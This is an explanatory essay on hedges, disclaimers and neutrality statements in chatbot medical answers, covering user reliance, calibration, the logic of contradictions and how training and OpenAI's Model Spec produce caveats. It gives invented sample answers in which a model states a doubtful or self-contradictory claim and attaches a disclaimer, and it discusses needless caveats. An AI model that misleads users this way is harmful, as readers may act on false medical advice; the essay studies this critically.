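# Hedges and disclaimers in language model answers, and whether they help users understand

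## Kinds of caveat, and what it means for one to help

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. People ask these chatbots about symptoms, drugs and test results, and a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. Many answers come with caveats, meaning any wording that limits what an answer claims. A caveat may be a single "probably", a sentence that takes no side, or a fixed notice beneath the chat window. Whether it helps depends on what it limits and what the reader does in response.

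Suppose that a man who takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, asks a chatbot whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore back. An invented reply, with the company's notice beneath it, might read:

> A few days of ibuprofen will probably not raise your blood pressure much. Some doctors advise against the combination and others allow it for short periods; I am not advocating for or against it. I am an AI, not a doctor. Please ask your pharmacist before you take it.
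>
> *This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information.*

The reply and the notice contain five kinds of caveat, and each limits something different.

| Kind | Wording in the example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "will probably not raise" | One claim, about blood pressure |
| Neutrality statement | "I am not advocating for or against it" | The model's stance on a disputed matter |
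| Role disclaimer | "I am an AI, not a doctor" | The speaker's authority |
| Referral | "ask your pharmacist before you take it" | The user's next step |
| General warning | "This assistant can make mistakes" | The whole product, whatever the question |

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) draw on linguistics to classify expressions that weaken a statement. Approximators such as "about" change the content, so "about 10 points" can be true when "10 points" is false. Plausibility shields such as "I think" leave the content unchanged but lower the speaker's commitment to it. Linguists disagree on whether shields count as hedges, but shields matter in medical answers, so "hedge" here means any wording that lowers the stated certainty of a particular claim. Hedges also vary widely in strength. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers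 that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

A neutrality statement has no such effect on the facts. If the man's reply misreports what doctors advise, the clause about not advocating doesn't correct the error. A role disclaimer can also leave the content unchanged. *NodeSyn* (2026), a work on synthetic data for testing AI systems, has a category for medical answers that disclose the model's lack of qualifications and then give instructions anyway. Its example is an answer with the words "I'm an AI, not a doctor" followed by specific doses of loperamide (a drug for diarrhoea), types of antibiotics and detailed advice on fluids.

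Researchers disagree on whether a referral to a medical professional is a disclaimer, and the choice greatly changes the counts. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, but excluded phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician". *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) counted advice to "consult medical professionals" as a generic disclaimer. Such advice appeared in 25% of ChatGPT's answers that agreed with a false health claim, 28% of GPT-4's and 32% of Bing Copilot's.

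*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counts referrals and role disclaimers separately. Across 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions, an automated judge found a referral in 85% and a role disclaimer in 11%. Human coders agreed less on referrals (0.39) than on role disclaimers (0.79), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers, also scores referrals separately from "disclaimer density", which runs from 1 (no disclaimers) to 5 (disclaimers dominate the response). But its sample answer for grade 4 combines an opening disclaimer, a hedge midway and a closing referral, so a single density score can mix three kinds of caveat.

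### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust and reliance are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that studies of AI advice still cite, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which for a chatbot means letting an answer affect one's decision. The man with the sore back may distrust chatbots and still take the ibuprofen because the pharmacy is closed, or he may trust the chatbot completely and not take the tablets because he dislikes taking them.

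Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people avoid both. They argue that trust scores cannot measure this, because appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Counting how often people follow the advice is not enough either. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well, but has not shown that they can spot the wrong answers.

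Calibration is the match between confidence, stated or felt, and how often the answers are right. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it states with 80% confidence are true. The same test applies to a user's confidence in the answers. A user who feels 80% sure of every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but still can't tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system in general. A caveat may improve a user's calibration without improving the resolution or specificity of their trust.

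### From doubt to a changed decision

A caveat can prevent a mistake through checking only if the user doubts the answer, checks it, finds the error and then decides differently. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate skepticism (recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking) from verification (checking it against one or more other sources) and from reliance. Within verification, they also separate attempting a check from detecting the error, since a user can check and still miss it.

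Suppose the reassurance about ibuprofen is wrong for the man in the example because his kidneys are weak and taking it with lisinopril could harm them. The word "probably" may make him uneasy, but he may take the tablet anyway. He may search the web, land on a page about back pain that doesn't mention lisinopril, and become more confident in the wrong answer. He may find a clear warning and still take the tablet because his back hurts tonight. Or he may decide against the tablet because of the hedge alone, without learning what was wrong with the reply. That would protect him this time, but if he treated every hedged answer the same way, he would also reject correct ones.

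A caveat can thus raise doubt without prompting the steps that should follow, such as checking the answer, so it matters what a study measures. Few studies measure doubt and checking separately, as Blanchard and colleagues note, and each of the usual measures covers only part of the sequence. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had participants answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. They recorded participants' confidence in the system's answer, clicks on its sources, agreement with the answer and the accuracy of their final answers. Agreement alone doesn't establish reliance, because a participant might have reached the same answer without the system. Comparing agreement between groups that saw hedges and groups that did not gives an indirect measure of how hedges affect reliance.

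Records of real conversations have a different gap, since they omit what users think or do elsewhere. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) treat uncertainty cues, disclaimers and refusals as separate features of an answer, and classify the user's next message as accepting, checking or challenging. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, and offering a correction counts as challenging. A user who looks the matter up elsewhere, finds the answer sound and carries on would be recorded as accepting it. The labels cover only visible acts, and Biswas and Lin state explicitly that these don't establish whether a user privately trusted the answer or successfully verified it.

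Self-reports also need careful interpretation, because a reader can sincerely report that a disclaimer influenced him and still act exactly as he would have without it. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), readers of advisory paragraphs described the influence of disclaimers as moderate, but their mean trust was 3.94 on a five-point scale, and they generally found the advice credible regardless of the disclaimer condition.

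### When a caveat carries information

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and all 100 include the line "this is not medical advice". The chance that any one answer is wrong is 20% whether or not the user reads the line, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike.

Now suppose that the caveat appears on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and on 10 of the 80 right ones.

| | With caveat | Without caveat | All answers |
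|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Right | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Chance of error | 60% | about 7% | 20% |

A user now has good reason to check an answer that carries the caveat, and less reason to check one that doesn't. The caveat appears on 75% of wrong answers and 12.5% of right ones, so it is six times as common on wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds of error by six, from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, which raises the probability of error from 20% to 60%. If every answer carried the caveat, the ratio would be 1 and seeing it would not change the odds.

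Even the selective caveat is far from a perfect guide. A user who rejects all 25 caveated answers avoids 15 errors but also loses 10 right answers, and still accepts five wrong ones. Checking the 25 would be better than rejecting them, if the checks succeed.

A caveat that appears on only some answers is informative only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. If it appeared on 25 answers at random, about five of those would be wrong, which is 20% again. Real caveats may vary for reasons other than error. Sharma and colleagues found that models added disclaimers more often for high-risk medical images, such as mammograms suspicious for cancer, than for low-risk ones. That may be sensible where a mistake would be serious, but a model can read an alarming scan correctly and a normal one wrongly. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, referrals appeared in 95% of answers when a patient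 or relative described the case and in 66% when a clinician described the same case, so much of the variation depended on who was asking. Referrals may also have been linked to error, but the audit had no answer key and could not test for this.

Some caveats appear in nearly all of a model's answers, or in almost none. One model in that audit, Qwen 3.5 Plus, put a role disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%. In the 100-answer example, a caveat on 91 answers could do little to help users spot errors. Even if all nine answers without it were right, the other 91 would be wrong 22% of the time, compared with 20% for the whole set. A caveat on only two answers could be a reliable sign of error, but it would leave at least 18 of the 20 errors unmarked.

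A caveat can therefore inform a user about a particular answer only if its presence varies with error. A uniform caveat may still help a user who overrates the system as a whole. Suppose checking an answer takes one unit of effort and acting on a wrong answer wastes ten. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%. A user who believes the system errs 5% of the time checks none of 100 answers, and the 20 wrong ones waste 200 units. If a general warning raises his estimate to the true 20%, he checks all 100, which takes 100 units. With the selective caveat he checks 25 answers and misses five errors among the rest, for a total of 75 units.

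These calculations assume that every check finds the error and that the user acts on it. If checks catch only half the errors, a user given the uniform warning loses 100 units to checking and 100 to missed errors, the same total as with no warning. The selective caveat would still reduce the average loss to 150 units. How much a uniform caveat helps therefore depends heavily on whether users can check answers easily and reliably, and with medical questions they often can't be sure of either.

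The distinction between uniform and selective caveats bears on three questions about language models. The first is why models add caveats that leave a contradiction or a false claim in place. The second is whether caveats help users judge medical answers or only make users more wary of all such answers. The third is what effect a caveat has in a confidently wrong answer, meaning a false answer whose wording gives no sign of doubt about the false claim. Such an answer may well include a role disclaimer and a referral.

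## Analysis of the text: why a neutrality statement leaves contradictions in place

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about a supplement for sore muscles and gets this invented answer:

> This supplement is safe for everyone. Many people take it after exercise to help their muscles recover. People with kidney disease should avoid it, because it can make their condition worse. I am not advocating for or against it.

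The opening claim that the supplement is safe for everyone includes people with kidney disease. The sentence about exercise reports a habit and conflicts with nothing. The kidney warning means that the supplement can harm some people, so the warning and the opening claim can't both be true. The last sentence is a neutrality statement about the model, not the supplement. Even if the model has no view, the answer still contains the contradiction.

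If a set of statements can't all be true at once, adding another statement doesn't change that. A later sentence can resolve the contradiction only by retracting or rewording an earlier one, as "I was wrong to say everyone" does. The sentence "I am not advocating for or against it" leaves the contradiction in place because it doesn't change any earlier claim.

The neutrality statement even adds a second conflict, because telling people with kidney disease to avoid the supplement is advocating against it, at least for them. Readers have to resolve both conflicts themselves, for example by charitably taking the neutrality statement to cover only healthy people and reading "everyone" as "nearly everyone", as people often do in conversation. Someone with kidney disease who stops after the first sentence has no chance to do so.

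Hedges would not necessarily remove the conflict either. If "probably" means a chance above 50%, the supplement can't be both probably safe for everyone and probably harmful to people with kidney disease, because the two claims exclude each other and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The model could consistently give the safety claim a 10% chance and the kidney warning a 90% chance. Readers would then know which claim to believe, which they can't learn from the neutrality statement.

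Three kinds of rewriting would remove the contradiction, and each requires the model to know something different.

| Repair | Reworded answer | What the model must know |
|---|---|---|
| Retract one claim | "I was wrong to call it safe for everyone. People with kidney disease should avoid it." | Which claim is false |
| State the condition | "It is safe for people with healthy kidneys. People with kidney disease should avoid it." | Where each claim holds |
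| Weigh the evidence | "The safety trials left out people with kidney disease. For them, the reports of harm are the better guide." | Where each claim comes from, and how strong its support is |

Stating the condition suits this example best, if the supplement is safe for people with healthy kidneys. A retraction alone would protect people with kidney disease but leave everyone else unsure. Weighing the evidence matters most when two claims concern the same people, for instance if one trial found harm in people with mild kidney disease and another found none.

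Weighing also requires the model to name its sources. Zhou and colleagues use the linguists' term "evidential markers" for phrases that indicate where information came from, and distinguish those that name a source ("Wikipedia says") from those that don't ("they said"). A reader can look up a named trial but has little way to check a claim attributed to "some people".

If the model can't make any of these repairs, it could still write, "I have given you conflicting information about kidney disease and don't know which part is right." The contradiction would remain, but the reader would know where it was and what to ask a pharmacist.

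### Disclaimers as protection for the speaker

Training partly explains why language models add neutrality statements even though these correct nothing, and the next section covers this. Sociologists and linguists have an older explanation for why people use such phrases, which is that they protect the speaker. They call these phrases disclaimers, a broader use of the word than in the role disclaimers of medical chatbots.

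Weatherall's encyclopedia entry *Disclaimer* (2023) traces the concept to the sociologists Hewitt and Stokes, who developed it in 1975 to understand how people manage their identities when they expect a listener to think badly of them. Their examples include "I'm not prejudiced but" and "I know this sounds stupid". Speakers use these phrases to try to deflect the judgement they expect, but the phrases don't make the remark that follows any less prejudiced or stupid.

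A disclaimer can also appear alongside statements that contradict it. Weatherall reproduces an interview extract from Potter and Wetherell's 1987 research on racism, in which a respondent says "I'm not anti them all you know". He accepts immigrants who are willing to "be like us", then asks why those who come for welfare don't stay at home. Potter and Wetherell argued that such contrasts and contradictions help make bias seem legitimate. The opening denial makes the complaint sound reasonable without changing its content.

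"I am not advocating for or against it" has a similar form. It is a response in advance to the charge that the model is promoting or attacking the supplement. The objection to the supplement answer is that it is inaccurate, and denying bias doesn't address that. The comparison is about the function of the wording and doesn't assume that a model has a reputation or wants to protect one.

Protective wording can also be precise. Hyland analysed 26 molecular biology articles and found that hedges help scientists anticipate opposition by stating claims with precision, caution and deference to colleagues. A neutrality statement neither changes a claim, as an approximator does, nor lowers the model's commitment to it, as a plausibility shield does.

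Leaving both claims in place also makes the supplement answer hard to prove wrong. A defender of the answer can point to the warning if the supplement harms someone with kidney disease, and to the opening claim if it turns out to be harmless. In *Hedging as a Fallacy of Language*, Jason (1988) proposed adding hedging to the fallacies of language that textbooks usually list, such as equivocation.

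A disclaimer can strengthen the impression it was meant to prevent. El-Alayli, Myers and colleagues (2008) found this in *I Don't Mean to Sound Arrogant, but…*, a series of studies on how people judge speakers who disclaim arrogance, laziness or selfishness. They examined five possible mechanisms and found most support for one based on expectation. Listeners who hear "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but" expect something arrogant, and that expectation makes the speaker seem more arrogant.

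By analogy, a neutrality statement might make readers suspect the model of taking a side, but its position matters. *Smoothing the rough edges*, an analysis of 120 research articles, separates antecedent disclaimers from subsequent ones. A phrase that comes before a remark can shape how a listener hears it. The neutrality statement in the supplement answer comes at the end, so it can't set readers' expectations, though it might prompt a suspicious reader to reread the text. Even a reader who looked for bias would not necessarily notice the contradiction about kidneys.

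Other research suggests the opposite. *The Use of Dispreferred Markers in Word of Mouth Communication* (Hamilton, Vohs and McGill, 2014) found that phrases such as "I don't want to be mean, but" in consumers' product reviews can raise the price that readers are willing to pay for the product. In the Chicago Booth interview *Ann L. McGill Doesn't Want to Be Mean*, McGill explains that readers of a negative review have to decide whether the reviewer is a crank. The phrase shows that the reviewer knows criticism is off-putting, which makes him more persuasive and likeable.

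The results may differ because audiences start with different opinions of the speaker. Wald (2023), in a conference poster on self-promotion, reported that a disclaimer about credibility made speakers with low credibility seem warmer, because it signalled self-awareness and sincerity. It did not help speakers whom the audience already viewed favourably. If the same were true of chatbots, a neutrality statement would improve a model's image mainly among people who distrusted it.

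Toomaneejinda and Paksasuk (2024), in *Multifunctional Disclaimers in Thai Communication*, surveyed 309 people in Thailand and interviewed 30. Participants thought that a disclaimer could seem insincere or even strengthen the criticism it introduced, depending on factors such as tone of voice and how well the two people knew each other. The study used a convenience sample and relied on people's own accounts of how they react, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, a chatbot's written answers have no tone of voice, so readers have fewer clues to sincerity.

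None of these researchers tested the phrase "I am not advocating for or against", or any disclaimer written by a language model. Applying their results to chatbots therefore means inferring from related wording, and the results conflict on whether the phrase would help or harm the model's image. The logical point about the supplement answer doesn't depend on these results.

### When declining to take a side is accurate

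Some conflicts in an answer reflect real disagreement between sources. For example, one medical society might recommend the supplement to healthy older people while another does not, because it considers the trials too small. A model can report both positions without contradicting itself, since it can be true that one society recommends the supplement and the other doesn't, even though they can't both be giving the best advice. A statement that the model isn't advocating for either position may then be accurate.

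In the supplement answer, by contrast, the model makes both claims itself. A simple test is to check who makes each claim. An answer that attributes conflicting claims to different named sources may be a fair report of a dispute, but if the model makes both claims itself, it has made a mistake. Declining to take a side doesn't correct that mistake, because one of the claims still needs to be changed.

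There is a good case for neutrality when a dispute is about values. Two people may agree that the supplement speeds recovery by a day and upsets the stomach of one in 20 people who take it, yet disagree on whether it is worth taking. No trial can settle that disagreement. An athlete before a race may reasonably choose differently from someone who gardens at weekends, and a model doesn't have the authority to tell both which choice is right. A neutrality statement can make clear that the decision is the user's.

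The case for neutrality is weaker when the dispute is about facts and the evidence is lopsided. If 20 good trials show no benefit and one small trial shows some, a model that says only that "studies disagree" misleads the user. It can respect the user's judgement by explaining how the evidence divides, which gives the user more to judge with, and leaving the choice to them.

A model can also profess neutrality in text that leans one way, as in another invented passage: "Many doctors now realise that the supplement helps older people keep their muscle. Some critics claim that it has risks. I am not advocating for or against it." The passage recommends nothing, but its verbs treat the two views differently. Zhou and colleagues describe "realise" as a factive verb, which presupposes that what follows is true. It would be wrong to say that a man realises Madrid is the capital of France, because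 it isn't. "Claim" doesn't presuppose that what follows is true. The passage therefore presents the benefit as a fact that doctors have discovered and the risk as an opinion that critics hold.

Choosing which facts to include can have the same effect, even if every verb is fair. A model might describe three benefits in detail and mention the kidney risk in half a sentence. The neutrality statement would then be true of the model's explicit recommendations but misleading about the content. To judge whether an answer is neutral, a reader has to compare what it includes with what it leaves out, which is difficult without already knowing the subject.

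Research on human persuasion gives some reason to doubt that a neutrality statement would make slanted text less persuasive. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier studies in which advertisements that presented two sides could persuade better than those with only positive messages, and evidence that mildly negative information can sometimes improve people's overall opinion of a product. An appearance of balance can thus strengthen a message. A neutrality statement might do the same if readers took it as a sign of honesty, or might weaken the message if it made them suspicious.

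An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by showing people the same slanted passage with or without the neutrality statement and measuring how far their opinions moved. A label such as "written by AI" would need a separate test. It identifies the author but not the missing facts, so any protection would probably come from lower trust in the author. That could reduce the influence of balanced answers as much as slanted ones.

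### Whether readers use a contradiction as a warning

A contradiction can be useful to readers because it proves that at least one claim is false, and they may be able to see it without knowing anything about the subject. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people notice contradictions and rely less on the answers that contain them.

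In the first study, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. In one answer, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, and also that each had hosted twice. Participants who noticed inconsistencies often asked more questions. One participant, who was asking whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded, saw ChatGPT change the car's year from 2008 to 2006 and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. But overreliance was common. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those, participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer.

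Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. By "explanation" they meant the supporting details that a chatbot usually adds to an answer, whether or not these reflect how the model reached it.

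| Participants who agreed with Theta | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is closer to what a good caveat should do. Agreement with wrong answers was high in every column partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

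The best combination depends on how often the system is right. At Theta's 50% accuracy, participants answered about 53% of questions correctly with sources only and about 52% with sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be about 69% and 74%. The extra agreement with right answers would outweigh the extra errors.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People who click may be more careful in general, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of clicking alone. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users of actual chatbots can't take for granted.

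Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. In another, it ranked skin above lungs in percentage of water, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but later mentioned echidnas as another.

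Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and with 69.7% when it contradicted itself. In written comments, 19 participants mentioned disagreeing with Theta when it contradicted itself. So some readers treat a contradiction as a sign of error and change their decisions because of it.

Many others didn't notice the contradiction, or noticed it and carried on. Participants accepted 108 of 155 such answers (69.7%), only slightly less than the about 73% of wrong answers they accepted without any explanation. The contradiction seems to have removed the extra persuasiveness of an explanation without making people much more suspicious than they would have been of an answer alone. Participants rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 on average for how well they justified the answer, not far below the 5.59 for consistent ones.

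These comparisons need caution because Kim and colleagues didn't control which answers contained contradictions. They found the three after collecting the material, so something else about those questions may have made participants more likely to reject Theta's answer. They also produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct. A model that makes a mistake unprompted might contradict itself more often or less often. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

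The contradictions were also unusually easy to use, because each explanation was under 180 words and spotting the conflict required no specialist knowledge. In the Brazil and skin questions, the figures also showed which answer was right. In the supplement answer, a reader who notices the conflict still doesn't know whether the safety claim or the kidney warning is false. Someone with kidney disease would be wise to follow the warning while checking, because needlessly avoiding a supplement is usually less harmful than damaging a kidney. In a longer answer, with the warning several paragraphs below the safety claim, they might never compare the two.

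Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect inconsistencies and highlight them for users. A neutrality statement might make them harder to notice. A reader who sees that the supplement is "safe for everyone" and also dangerous for some people might conclude that the model has made a mistake. But if the answer ends with "I am not advocating for or against it", the reader might think he has read two sides of a debate. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by adding the sentence to half of a set of self-contradictory answers and comparing how many people still relied on the answers with and without it.

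## Training methods and developers' rules: why models add caveats

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and caveats can come from any of them. They first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. Most then train it on example answers that show how an assistant should reply, and then use preference training to adjust it towards answers that raters prefer. Once the model is in use, the developer or a business building a product on it can add written instructions that users don't normally see.

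Stages of training can conflict. Raters may give hedged answers lower scores while a company's guidelines call for disclaimers. A model trained on both could learn to state a doubtful claim firmly and then add "I am an AI, not a doctor."

### Imitation of cautious text

Drug leaflets include advice to ask a doctor, and encyclopedias set out both sides of a dispute without taking one. A base model trained on such text will tend to produce similar phrases, even if none of its developers wanted them.

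There is some evidence that models hedge even before preference training, in which raters score their answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared base models from two families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-2, with later versions that had been through this training. Given the same prompts, the base models produced more hedges than expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure".

Role disclaimers such as "I am an AI" are harder to explain as copies of human writing. Doctors and pharmacists don't write that phrase, so a model can't have copied it from them. Newer base models may have picked it up from chatbot answers that people posted online, but this is a guess.

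Imitation might also explain why a sensible caveat can accompany a false claim. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that base models will make some false claims even if their training text contains no errors. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They show that if the model is well calibrated and there are far more ways to be wrong than right, its rate of false output must be at least about twice its error rate on a judging test in which half the statements are true.

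Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a person's birthday, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The same reasoning suggests that a model will learn "ask your doctor" long before it learns how two uncommon drugs interact, because the phrase appears on many pages about health and the interaction may appear on only one. This extends to caveats an argument that Kalai and colleagues make only about facts.

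### Example answers and written rules

At the next stage, people write or select example answers that follow the company's guidelines, and the model learns to answer in the same way. Some companies publish their guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the document's principles, and admits that the models in its products don't yet fully do so.

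That edition contains explicit instructions for two of the caveats in the ibuprofen reply. On medical, legal and financial matters, the model should inform users without giving definitive advice better left to a licensed professional. It should also include a short disclaimer that it is not a professional, a recommendation to seek licensed help, or both. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can override this rule, but ordinary users can't.

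The examples show that OpenAI wants more than a stock phrase. In one, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that a drop in blood pressure typically causes this, lists common reasons for it, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. It doesn't include a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor. The rejected answer gives only a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." In another example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and OpenAI rejects an answer that opens with "I'm not a licensed financial advisor" and then gives no real help. It also rejects "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as a reply to someone who mentions suicide.

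Still, this rule applies based on the subject of the question, regardless of how likely the model is to be wrong. A model that followed it perfectly would add the same caveat to correct and incorrect medical answers.

A separate rule covers hedges, and that one does depend on the model's uncertainty. OpenAI advises expressing uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, with more explicit wording where a mistake could cause serious harm. The model should normally use everyday language instead of percentages: "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, "I think" when it has one that could well be wrong, and "if my sources are correct" when the doubt has a particular source. OpenAI ranks the possible results from best to worst:

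1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Under this ranking, a needless hedge is a small fault. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", a fixed string of 32 characters that a computer can calculate from the word. OpenAI rates the correct string as a good answer, but finds "minor issues" if it follows "If I remember correctly". For a less common word, whose hash the model has not memorised, OpenAI rejects the wrong string with or without "I believe", and approves an answer that admits uncertainty and names a tool that can calculate the hash.

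OpenAI's rules on neutrality separate facts from values. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should give context without taking a stance, so if a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, "I don't have any opinions on that" is an acceptable reply. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the model should simply say yes rather than call this a complex question with many perspectives.

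OpenAI approves one answer that resembles "I am not advocating for or against". A user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies, "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" The neutrality statement does no harm there because the model corrects the user first and does not retract the correction. In another example, a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind, and OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm not here to convince you!" because the user had asked for persuasion.

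These rules don't justify the contradictory supplement answer from the previous section. OpenAI asks the model to avoid reasoning mistakes and to acknowledge and correct any significant ones. It considers "Sydney" alone a violation when the question is Australia's capital, but sees only "minor issues" in an answer that says Sydney and then changes it to Canberra. OpenAI also counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways of steering a user, so a closing statement of neutrality would not excuse a slanted passage.

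Written rules describe what a company wants from its models, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI tested its own models against the *Model Spec* and reported compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, so they don't measure how often a model adds a needless disclaimer or omits a useful hedge.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised its rules on August 18, 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises and to add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

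### Preference training and the raters' dislike of hedges

In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They usually fit the model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts the raters' choices. If answer A scores *g* points more than answer B, the predicted odds that a rater picks A are *e*<sup>*g*</sup> to 1, where *e* is about 2.718. The developers then train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers.

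A small bias among raters can grow much larger in the last step of training. Suppose two answers differ only in a hedge, and raters choose the plain one in 52 of 100 pairs. The odds are about 1.08 to 1, so the score gap is only 0.08. But a chatbot that simply maximised its score would give the plain answer every time.

Developers usually limit this by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the model they started with. In the standard version of the method, the best trade-off multiplies the starting odds of a plain answer by *e*<sup>*g*/*β*</sup>, where *g* reflects the raters' slight preference for plain answers and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model hedged in half of its answers. With *β* at 0.05, the odds of a plain answer rise to about 5 to 1, and hedges fall to 17% of answers. With the same preference but a weaker penalty of 0.02, they fall below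 2%. These values of *β* are only illustrative.

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for a bias against hedging in four public collections of rated answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters liked hedged texts least, preferring them 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with phrases such as "I'm certain".

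The researchers also tested a public reward model trained on these collections. They gave it questions about capital cities and the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. On the usual scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges would mean odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the plain opening, far more lopsided than the raters' actual choices.

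Both results have weaknesses. Raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse in other ways, and the counts don't separate those cases from rejections caused by the hedge. The reward model scored fragments that named no city, and its scores for complete answers may differ. Better evidence would come from pairs of complete answers that are identical except for the hedge.

A third comparison, between models at different training stages, also suggests that preference training reduces hedging. It included a base GPT-3 model, one trained on example answers, and one given preference training. The first two produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the third reversed the pattern, as did the LLaMA-2 models after preference training. This is the most direct evidence in the work for the effect, but it comes from comparing finished models, which may also differ in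 other ways.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil cite a later study, by Ulmer and colleagues in 2025, which found that models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. Pressure from users may have a similar effect to pressure from raters. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it announced fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. It didn't specify which caveats it had reduced, or by how much.

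### How users read the missing hedges

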